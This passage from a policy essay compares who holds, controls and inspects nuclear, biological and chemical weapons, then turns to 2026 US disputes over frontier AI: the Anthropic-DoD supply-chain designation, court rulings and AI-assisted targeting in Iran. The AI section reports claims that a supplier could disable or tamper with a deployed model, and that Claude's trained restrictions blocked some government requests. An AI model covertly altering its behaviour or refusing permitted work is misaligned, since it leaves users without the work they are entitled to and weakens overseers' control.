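| State | Who holds the warheads | Who can unlock or mate them | Who orders use | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 12th Main Directorate; military units once mated | Directorate troops mate*; General Staff has launch codes | President, with defence minister and chief of General Staff* | Defence Ministry's own officers |
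| Britain | Royal Navy | Submarine crew, with no outside code | Prime minister | Ministry regulator; civilian regulator at factories |
| France | Air force and navy | Crews, after the president's order passes two chains | President | General reporting to president; gendarmerie unit |
| China | Rocket Force warhead organisation; navy at sea* | Warhead units, on a separate order* | Central Military Commission, in practice Xi* | Unknown |
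| India | Scientists until about 2017, then increasingly the military* | Scientists and military together; crews at sea* | Prime minister | No outside body known |
| Pakistan | Strategic Plans Division* | The division, with a code split among three people* | National Command Authority; army decisive* | The division itself* |
| Israel | Unknown | Two or more officials* | Prime minister and at least one other* | No outside body known |
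| South Africa, 1980s | Armscor | Armscor staff* | Head of government* | Nobody until the bombs were gone |

Inspection is the weakest part of civilian oversight in these countries. Slocombe points out that no country acquired nuclear weapons after a meaningful public debate, and that even in democracies, parliaments knew very little about the decision. The French and Israeli governments have kept later decisions about their arsenals almost as secret. No body in these countries has access like that of the American joint committee at its height.

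### Whether civilian custody depends on low readiness

Every known case of civilian custody has involved weapons that their owners did not expect to fire within minutes. The AEC's share of the American stockpile shrank as the bombers went on alert. India's scientists held the cores while India planned to retaliate slowly, but their control has weakened as India has acquired missile submarines and canister-stored missiles. Custody by the Soviet ministry and by Armscor fits the pattern, with two qualifications. Soldiers staffed the Soviet depots, and South Africa ended its programme before raising its weapons' readiness, so the pattern was never tested there.

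Low readiness alone does not lead to civilian custody. Pakistan apparently keeps warheads and missiles apart in peacetime, China long did, and Russia still does with its shorter-range weapons, yet military organisations hold the warheads in all three. Civilian custody therefore requires both low readiness and a government that wants civilians to hold the warheads, though this conclusion rests on four cases.

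A force at high readiness can still have some kinds of independent custodian. AEC civilians kept capsules at American bomber bases for a time in the 1950s, though this caused some delay. France keeps missile submarines at sea and still runs its security chain alongside the military one. A ready force cannot easily let a civilian agency hold back part of the weapon, but it can accommodate a body that verifies orders and reports through a separate chain, because that body can do its work while the weapons stay complete.

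### Whether split custody guards against coups

It is harder to show that party and military regimes split custody mainly because they fear coups. Storing warheads away from their missiles protects against mutiny, fire and theft, so separate storage alone doesn't show why a regime chose it. A better test is whether the separate custodians answer to different superiors, which is necessary to stop a disloyal commander but not to prevent an accident.

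The Soviet Union partly passes this test. At least until the early 1990s, the General Staff and the commanders of the forces had to send separate codes. Verkhovtsev writes that the original principles of custody, including the division of functions inside the military, were meant to prevent unauthorised use. This is the closest any of these countries comes to a documented motive. But unauthorised use includes use by a single deranged officer as well as use in an organised coup, and Verkhovtsev also lists safety and readiness among the system's basic aims. China's separate orders for missiles and warheads, if they exist, would fit the claim well. But China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first could also explain its central storage, because it left little need for missiles ready to fire.

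Pakistan counts against the claim. Its army is the institution most likely to carry out a coup, and the changes of 2025 put more of the nuclear command under one officer instead of dividing it among rivals. The army chief recommends who commands the strategic forces, so he can recommend a loyal subordinate. That might protect him from other generals, but it does not protect an elected government from him.

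Democracies have also feared disloyal officers. American legislators wanted coded locks on nuclear weapons in Europe partly because they feared a mutiny, and France built its parallel chain soon after a revolt by its generals. A government's experience of disloyal officers seems to explain these arrangements at least as well as its type of regime does. Dividing custody constrains only people below the level at which power is divided. Sokolski and Tertrais' book warns that people with enough authority can find ways around any protection, and in Moscow in 1991 some of the men who could have refused the plotters' orders were plotters themselves.

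## Biological and chemical weapons

Most nuclear safeguards assume that a weapon is an object someone can count, lock up and guard. That assumption holds fairly well for chemical munitions, although wind can carry their contents past any fence, but it fails for bacteria because they reproduce. An inventory would reveal the theft of a warhead, but a scientist could take a drop of anthrax culture and grow more elsewhere without anything appearing to be missing. Biological weapons programmes are also easier to hide, because much of the equipment that makes vaccines can make weapons.

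### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it, and in April 1974 set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that led the largest biological weapons programme known. Biopreparat employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and had five large research institutes that did mainly military work, three pilot plants, and five factories that could make either civilian or military products. Its scientists engineered bacteria to resist a range of antibiotics. Soviet officials had used a similar disguise in the 1950s, when they hid wartime production lines for germ weapons inside new civilian plants.

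Biopreparat's first deputy director, Kanatzhan Alibekov, was an army colonel. The AEC also employed officers and made weapons for the armed forces, but it could refuse a military request and answered to Congress as well as the president. Biopreparat had no comparable independence. The Communist Party's leaders were civilians and must have approved so large a programme, but its civilian label gave them no more control than they would have had over an openly military one.

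The Soviet biological weapons programme's civilian cover made outside checking harder. Foreign governments would have known where to look if the weapons laboratories had been acknowledged, but a drug factory had an innocent explanation for its equipment. Western governments learned the programme's true size only from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat biologist, reached Britain in 1989 and described a programme ten times larger than they had suspected. A second defector, Alibekov, confirmed his account in 1992.

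### The release at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, an anthrax epidemic killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million east of Moscow. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city. According to the National Security Archive, they found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around it. An independent team could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

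The team's findings appear in Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers interviewed families, read gravestones and used notes that pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies. They also had a list of 68 dead, which the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate relatives. They removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man:

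68 − 3 + 1 = 66 deaths

They also traced 11 survivors. They mapped where 66 of the 77 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April, and 60 of those locations were in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running south from Compound 19. Sheep and cattle had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 km away. Five of the victims lived and worked outside the strip but had attended reserve classes that began on Monday 2 April at an army base inside it. The wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever for the rest of the month. The spores must therefore have escaped from Compound 19 on 2 April.

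Witnesses have put the death toll at about 105, and one article suggested a thousand. The most reliable figure is 66, which is based on individual cases. It could be somewhat low, because the researchers did no interviews inside Compound 19, where about 5,000 people lived. A toll of a thousand is hard to believe, since it would mean almost all the victims' families had received no compensation.

Meselson and colleagues did not establish what had gone wrong. A later paper, *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, reports that someone removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and that the machinery then ran for several hours. By the 1994 estimate, between a few milligrams and almost a gram escaped, too little for any stocktaking to detect.

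Secrecy probably increased the number of deaths. The military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. Doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the release. Of the 62 victims whose dates of death appear in the 1994 case table, 41 died after that day. Anthrax spores can lie dormant in the lungs for weeks, so a prompt warning would have let doctors give many of these people antibiotics before they fell ill. Instead, the authorities put up posters about sick animals and burned uninspected meat at checkpoints.

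### The anthrax letters of 2001

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to two American senators and several news organisations. Twenty-two people developed the disease and five died. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, a civilian scientist at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, prepared and posted the letters alone. Genetic tests had led the FBI to a flask of spores, labelled RMR-1029, that Ivins had created in 1997. Just before each mailing, he had worked alone late at night in the laboratory where the flask was kept, and he could not give investigators a convincing reason. They said they had ruled out everyone else with access to the flask or to samples from it.

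Ivins died in July 2008, before prosecutors had sought an indictment, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council committee reviewed the science at the FBI's request. Its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with RMR-1029 as the source, but some of the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and the FBI had not rigorously explored that possibility. The committee took no view on Ivins's guilt.

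The FBI replied that the investigation as a whole, not science alone, had decided the case, according to Fox News' *Panel finds no conclusive evidence to identify source of 2001 anthrax attacks*. That fairly describes how investigators work, but it does not fully answer the objection. Investigators had used the flask to narrow a field of more than 1,000 people to a few, and to clear Steven Hatfill, a former scientist at the institute whom they had publicly identified as a person of interest. If the link to the flask is weaker than the Justice Department stated, so is the reasoning that eliminated everyone without access to it.

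Even if the spores came from the flask RMR-1029, an inventory would probably not have exposed the theft. The committee found that the flask could not have been the immediate source and that someone must have grown a fresh batch from it, which would have required only a small sample.

A two-person rule would have been more useful because it would have kept any scientist from working alone with the flask at night. The second person would have needed to tell a forbidden task from a normal one, since growing anthrax was part of Ivins's job but drying it into powder was not allowed. A trained colleague might have noticed the drying.

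Screening also failed. A court-ordered panel found that Ivins had a history of mental illness that would have disqualified him from a security clearance, according to CBS News' *Panel*. He left this history off his annual medical forms, but he had named a psychiatrist in his disclosures and signed waivers giving access to his records. Background investigators never interviewed the psychiatrist. In his last months at the institute, colleagues saw his condition deteriorate and did not report it.

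According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How did anthrax suspect Ivins keep security clearance?*, the FBI seized the flask in April 2004 after finding that Ivins had submitted samples from a different source. The Army still granted him a clearance that September, and he could work with the Ames strain, which was used in the letters, until November 2007. Investigators may not have wanted to alert him, but a nuclear commander could have taken someone under his command off sensitive duty on much weaker grounds.

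### Live anthrax from Dugway

Laboratories can often use dead anthrax bacteria to develop detectors and treatments. Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, supplied these laboratories with spores it had killed with gamma radiation. After irradiating each batch, staff tested a sample for live spores. If nothing grew, they issued a "death certificate" and could ship the batch by ordinary courier.

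On 22 May 2015 a commercial laboratory in Maryland reported live anthrax spores in a delivery from the U.S. Army's Dugway Proving Ground. According to the Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), Dugway had certified 86 batches as dead since 2004. When staff used a new method to retest the 33 batches they still had, they found live spores in 17. Samples from those 17 had gone to 194 laboratories across all 50 states and nine foreign countries. The Government Accountability Office counted 575 shipments. Nobody fell ill, but 31 laboratory workers took antibiotics as a precaution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* (2016).

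The radiation had not killed every spore, and the test had not detected the survivors. Such a test has an unavoidable limit, because testing a whole batch would use it up. Suppose a technician tests 5 per cent of a batch that contains ten live spores scattered at random. The chance that the sample includes none of them is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The technician would certify that batch as dead about six times in ten. Certifying live anthrax as dead also removed later safeguards, because a laboratory needs federal registration to hold live anthrax but not dead anthrax. Whether most of the other rules applied therefore depended on one unreliable test.

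A Defense Department review in July 2015 found that staff appeared to have followed their own protocols correctly, but that the protocols were deficient in radiation dosing, testing and contamination control, according to Inside Defense. The Army's investigators, however, reported in December that some staff had manipulated or carelessly prepared the death certificates, and that leaders had tolerated complacency since at least 2008. They named twelve people the Army should consider holding accountable, but could not show that any one failure had caused the shipments. Faulty protocols better explain the live spores in half the surviving batches, although the unreliable certificates make it hard to know how closely staff followed the protocols.

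As at Minot, the recipient discovered the problem. Inspectors had missed it for the same reasons as at nuclear bases. They visited every two or three years with advance notice, and the laboratories cut back their work with dangerous agents beforehand. The inspectors checked written procedures and the building's condition but did not review how staff produced the killed spores.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian agency, registers every laboratory that holds dangerous pathogens, including military ones, and can close a laboratory by suspending its registration. The safety board for nuclear weapons plants has never had this kind of authority. In August 2015 Army investigators found anthrax contamination outside the sealed equipment at Dugway and told the CDC. The CDC inspected the laboratory and, within days, suspended its registration for anthrax and then for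 all such agents. But it acted only after a customer had found live spores and the Army had found contamination, so its power to close the laboratory had been of little use without inspectors who examined the step that was failing.

GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) found that DoD had made progress on the Army investigation's 35 recommendations but still needed to manage its biological safety programme better.

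### The sheep of Skull Valley

An earlier scandal at Dugway began on 13 March 1968, when a jet sprayed 320 gallons of the nerve agent VX in a weapons test. According to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Death of 6,000 Sheep Spurred the American Debate*, a fault in the jet's tanks released some of the agent too high, and the wind carried it off the range. The next day sheep were dying in Skull Valley, about 27 miles away. Axios' *Flashback* (2024) puts the deaths at about 6,400 in a week. *The Public Health Service Role in the Disposal of Chemical Munitions* (Brown, Anderson and Caldwell, 1985) reports about 4,500 deaths among more than 6,000 affected animals.

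Dugway's spokesmen denied any test until 21 March, when Senator Frank Moss of Utah released a Pentagon document describing it. A federal health laboratory in Atlanta then compared samples from the sheep and their forage with agent supplied by the Army and found the same chemical. The Army paid the main rancher $376,685 but never accepted responsibility. It also tested local residents' blood and reported normal results. The Deseret News article *Nerve gas likely caused lifelong ills* (1994) found that the Army had excluded clearly below-normal results from some Dugway employees who lived in the valley.

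In February 1969, Representative Richard McCarthy of New York saw a television documentary about the deaths, which might otherwise have remained a local matter. He prompted hearings that revealed that the Army disposed of old chemical weapons by loading them onto ships and sinking them. In July, a nerve agent leak injured 24 people at an American base on Okinawa. Congress passed new controls that November.

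The law remains in force in the U.S. Code as *Transportation, open air testing, and disposal* (2021). It bars DoD from spending any money on moving lethal chemical agents or any biological warfare agent to or from a base, or on testing them in the open air, until DoD has completed four steps. In 1970, Congress extended the rule to disposal, which does not require the first step.

1. The secretary of defense decides that the operation is necessary for national security.
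2. The secretary sends the details to the health secretary, who may have the surgeon general and other experts review the dangers and recommend precautions.
3. The secretary of defense puts those precautions into effect.
4. The secretary notifies Congress, 10 days ahead for transport and 30 days ahead for testing or disposal, and warns the governor of any state on the route.

If the precautions would prevent the operation, only the president can override them, and he must explain the decision to Congress. This gives health officials a stronger position than the nuclear safety board, whose recommendations the energy secretary can reject. The weak point is the second step, where the health secretary "may" order a review but does not have to.

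Brown and colleagues, who worked for the CDC, report that its reviewers read the Army's plan, visited the site, checked whether its laboratory could detect a leak quickly, and looked at local hospitals and disaster plans. If an alarm sounded during disposal, work stopped automatically and resumed only after the CDC had investigated. By 1985 the Army had destroyed more than 8.5 million pounds of lethal chemical agents without a death or permanent injury. It had done no open-air tests of chemical warfare agents since the law passed. Public anger might have ended the tests anyway, but the law made it difficult to resume them quietly.

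### Destroying the chemical stockpile

In 1985 Congress ordered DoD to destroy its lethal chemical weapons and gave the work to the Army. Vergun's *DOD celebrates safe destruction of its last chemical agents* reports that the stockpile had once held about 30,600 tons of agent. In 1994 Congress barred the Army from moving stockpiled munitions across state lines, so it could not send them all to one remote plant, and communities near the depots had to live with the destruction as well as the storage.

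The Army kept custody throughout, but several outside bodies watched the work:

| Body | Task | Power to stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| CDC | Reviewed plans, visited plants, investigated alarms | Yes, unless the president overrode it |
| National Research Council | Advised on methods and followed up its own recommendations | None |
| Citizens' advisory commissions | Took local and state concerns to the Army | None |
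| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Verified destruction under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention | None, but could decline to confirm it |

In 1969 the National Research Council advised against dumping chemical weapons at sea, and in 1984 another of its committees reviewed disposal methods. Incineration became the Army's standard method. A standing committee then reviewed individual plants, and in 1999 the Council published a follow-up on whether the plant at Tooele, Utah, had acted on earlier advice. Opponents of incineration doubted the committee's independence. In *The National Research Council* (2003), the Chemical Weapons Working Group, a citizens' organisation, asked whether the committee was a "rubber stamp", recalling that the Army had cited the Council's prestige when it presented its plans to residents in 1984. The Council's reputation could help the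 Army reassure the public even if the Army ignored its advice.

Congress provided for the citizens' commissions in 1992. Each state's governor appointed the members, most of them from the area around the chemical weapons depot, and the Army had to send a representative to hear them. The commissions could not block a destruction plant, but residents lobbied Congress, and Congress required the Army to consider alternatives to burning the weapons. At its last two sites, in Colorado and Kentucky, the Army relied mainly on chemical neutralisation.

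In 1992 Congress set a deadline of the end of 2004 for destroying the chemical weapons, but workers in Kentucky did not destroy the last munition, a rocket filled with sarin, until 7 July 2023. The programme finished several times over budget, according to Task & Purpose. Local opposition and outside review probably account for some of the delay. But GAO's *Chemical Weapons*, a 2003 audit, also recorded repeated transfers of responsibility between DoD and the Army, which no outside reviewer had asked for.

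The OPCW (2023) confirmed that its member states had destroyed every chemical weapon they had declared. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, this was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors could do this because munitions, unlike bacterial cultures, remain countable until they are destroyed. But the confirmation covers only what governments declared. Rozei (2023) notes in *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* that Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

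The Army also had less reason to resist its overseers than a nuclear force would. The munitions had a shelf life of 20 to 30 years, many were leaking or obsolete, and no war plan depended on having them ready. When an alarm stopped work at a disposal plant, it delayed disposal without weakening the military.

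## Who holds and controls advanced AI

Private companies developed the most capable AI models, known as frontier AI, and the armed forces are their customers. In 1945 the Army already held every atomic bomb, and Congress had to decide whether to transfer them to civilians. Frontier AI, by contrast, began with civilians, so the American disputes of 2026 were about how much control over it the government could demand from its makers.

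### Four powers over one model

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The company that trained the model owns the weights. It usually keeps them secret and sells access to the model, which it runs on its own or rented computers.

A company can hand over a complete AI model and still keep a copy, which is impossible with a warhead. Since March 2025, DoD has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude model for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic supplies each version to DoD or a contractor and afterwards cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. DoD still depends on Anthropic for new versions.

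Companies also make the main judgement about safety. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI, which had written the threshold itself, planned to release the model widely but to limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first.

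The company that develops an AI model sets general rules in a usage policy, and customers decide what to do within them. The president authorises the use of nuclear weapons, but no single official does so for an AI model.

| Power | US nuclear warhead | US frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Federal government | The company |
| Possession | Armed forces | The company and its cloud providers; DoD or its contractors for military copies |
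| Judging safety | Energy Department laboratories and DoD | The company; civilian agencies by agreement; DoD for its own use |
| Permission to use | President | The company's contracts and policies; commanders within them |

### What US agencies can require

No federal agency has a general power to license frontier models or stop their release. Several have narrower powers.

| Body | What it can do | What it cannot do |
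|---|---|---|
| DoD | Choose suppliers, set contract terms, test models before using them, exclude a supplier as a security risk | Set rules for models sold to everyone else |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Set security requirements for classified and other national security systems | Order a private laboratory to stop research |
| Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Test models under voluntary agreements | Block a release |
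| Energy Department | Test models for dangerous nuclear knowledge; enforce secrecy about weapon design | Block a release |
| Congress | Pass laws, control budgets, question officials and executives | Direct day-to-day use |

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The department's export-control office has stronger powers. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May.

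The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has worked with Anthropic on a tool that detects dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. Such cooperation depends on good relations between the company and the government. In March 2026, after the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the NNSA told its teams to pause any NNSA-funded work that used the company's models.

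A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers to submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill would let a civilian agency delay a release, which Commerce's centre cannot do.

The White House has focused mostly on getting AI models into government use. In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to deploy new models within a month. He also called for reliable and controllable AI, but Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that the memorandum named no office to ensure this and provided no money for the work.

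### The limits Anthropic wanted

Anthropic was an established defence supplier before the dispute. DoD had given it a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for DoD already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

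In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Department of Defense (DoD) began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, DoD's general AI platform. DoD asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered DoD to include similar wording in all its contracts for AI services.

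Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company limited Claude's use in autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet carry it out reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He said it limited surveillance because it thought AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address".

The January raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela added to the distrust. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about the use of its technology in the raid. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for DoD, wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told DoD that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael identified nothing the company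 had done to prevent it.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over DoD. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make it provide Claude without the limits. This second threat treated Anthropic as essential to national defence, although the first treated it as a security risk.

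### The designation

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving DoD and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do business with the company. The government later conceded that he had no legal authority to impose that ban on contractors.

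The formal determination followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. DoD rules required the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with the company. On 4 March he emailed Amodei that they were "very close here".

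### Two courts and two laws

DoD had used two separate laws, and Congress had assigned them to different courts. Anthropic won under one and lost under the other.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A DoD procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
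| Was Anthropic a risk? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Why did DoD act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Should the company have had a hearing first? | Yes | No; a later chance to respond was enough |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the law concerned covert attacks, not a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. DoD had also abandoned much of its case after Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models. DoD's early filings had warned that the company might switch Claude off during an operation, but the government now argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same, and that DoD had not explained in its file why its own tests of each new version would miss the tampering.

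In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit took a broader view of manipulation. Anthropic openly trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. One known case involved the CDC, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". DoD could not avoid the problem by keeping an old version, because it needed new ones.

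In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" alongside nearby verbs such as "sabotage" and concluded that it meant deliberate deception. Her reading is more convincing, because on the majority's reading almost any supplier that built safety limits into its product could qualify, however openly it described them. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the legislative history also points to different threats from those the majority drew from dictionary definitions.

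The evidence on DoD's motive is more mixed. Hegseth demanded in his ultimatum that Anthropic accept the clause, not that it stay silent, which supports the appeals court. But Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", so it is hard to argue that the company's public statements played no part.

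The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings could stand. DoD could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for the department, while Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's business elsewhere. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse predicted that day that it would probably grant the request, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

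### Who should set the limits

Hegseth argued on democratic grounds that the commander-in-chief and the American people should determine what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) added the practical argument that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but commanders cannot plan around a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told DoD in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception.

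Anthropic accepted that DoD, not private companies, makes military decisions. It saw its limits on use as conditions of sale and repeatedly offered to help DoD move to another supplier. The limits gave Anthropic only a weak veto, because it could neither see how DoD used Claude Gov nor intervene, and so could not have enforced them during an operation.

The company's two limits should be judged separately. One depends on whether Claude can reliably choose targets, which is a technical question. The company knows more about Claude's failures than anyone else, so DoD should need good evidence to overrule it, though DoD can gather that evidence through its own tests. The other limit concerns whether the government may use AI to watch Americans on a large scale. A company has no special claim to decide that political question, and if the law is out of date, Congress should change it.

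The "all lawful uses" clause would also let DoD, the customer, set many of the limits on its own conduct. No statute covers autonomous weapons, and the main American rules on them are in a DoD directive, which DoD can rewrite. Neither side's proposal gave an outside body any part in the decision.

DoD was entitled to buy from another supplier, as Lin also said, and on 1 May it increased the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. That reduced any single company's bargaining power without a blacklist. The designation went further, because other suppliers could see what might happen if they raised a similar objection. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

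### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The government's relationship with the same companies looked very different when their models found weaknesses in encryption. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so better programming cannot remove them. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics and were designed to withstand quantum computers.

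OpenAI and Anthropic had reported the findings to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the NSA urged a rapid move to the new standards but did not name the companies' work as the reason. The companies did not say which algorithms were weak. They also decided not to publish their methods and restricted access to the research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Both companies brought their own switch to the new standards forward to the first half of 2027.

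In July Anthropic had made the opposite choice and published less serious results. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication helped other researchers at little risk. Information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, but no such rule covered these discoveries, and the companies had to decide case by case whether to publish.

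The New York Times reported that the NSA had gone beyond consultation and, weeks earlier, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". The joint statement did not mention a pause. By 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

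These accounts may be less contradictory than they look, since an agency could ask for limits on one kind of research and still deny that it was slowing AI. A short pause could give banks and governments time to replace weak encryption. A long pause would help less because, as the companies pointed out, "American labs are not the only research labs."

The larger weakness is that there is no public procedure. The NSA could ask for a halt but had no general power to order one, and the companies could agree or refuse without telling anyone. If such a request stays secret, a court has nothing to review, and Congress learns of it only if someone chooses to tell it. The NSA is also part of DoD, which was then defending its claim that Anthropic was a security risk. Lin's order cites news reports that the NSA had begun using Mythos, another Anthropic model, in April.

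### AI in the Iran campaign

American forces were attacking Iran by 28 February 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Central Command, which ran the campaign, still used Claude, as the phase-out period allowed. Claude worked through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps staff select targets. Kane and Chaudhry report that Claude helped generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. According to a book on Maven that they cite, the programme has since reached 5,000 targets in a day.

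The military said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. On 16 September witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Whether it is enough depends partly on staffing. If a careful check took ten minutes, 5,000 targets would need:

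5,000 × 10 minutes = 50,000 minutes ≈ 35 people working around the clock

A large headquarters could find 35 reviewers, but giving them independent information would be harder. A reviewer who sees only the target, reasons and supporting images that the system selected can confirm that the recommendation is consistent but may not notice if it is wrong.

### Promoters and reviewers inside DoD

DoD's January 2026 AI strategy requires its organisations to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them. Kane and Chaudhry support removing many of the old barriers but argue that DoD has not built the staff or facilities to evaluate what it now adopts. DoD missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

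DoD's main independent tester is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the office in 1983 so that a civilian outside the weapons programmes would judge whether new equipment worked in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46. DoD also moved that year to close its office for reducing civilian harm in war. The testing office survived because it is established by law, a protection that offices created only by a secretary's order lack. The Barrier Removal Board also cannot waive a test that Congress has required.

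The Anthropic case also showed that civilian control does not guarantee independent review. Michael told the court that his research and engineering office had taken over assessments of supply-chain risk from AI after DoD's reorganisations in 2025. The civilian official who wanted the technology and negotiated its terms therefore also judged whether the supplier was safe.

DoD is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes. A single command would make it clearer who is responsible for these weapons. But the command would also be their main user, so someone outside it would need to judge their safety.

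### China

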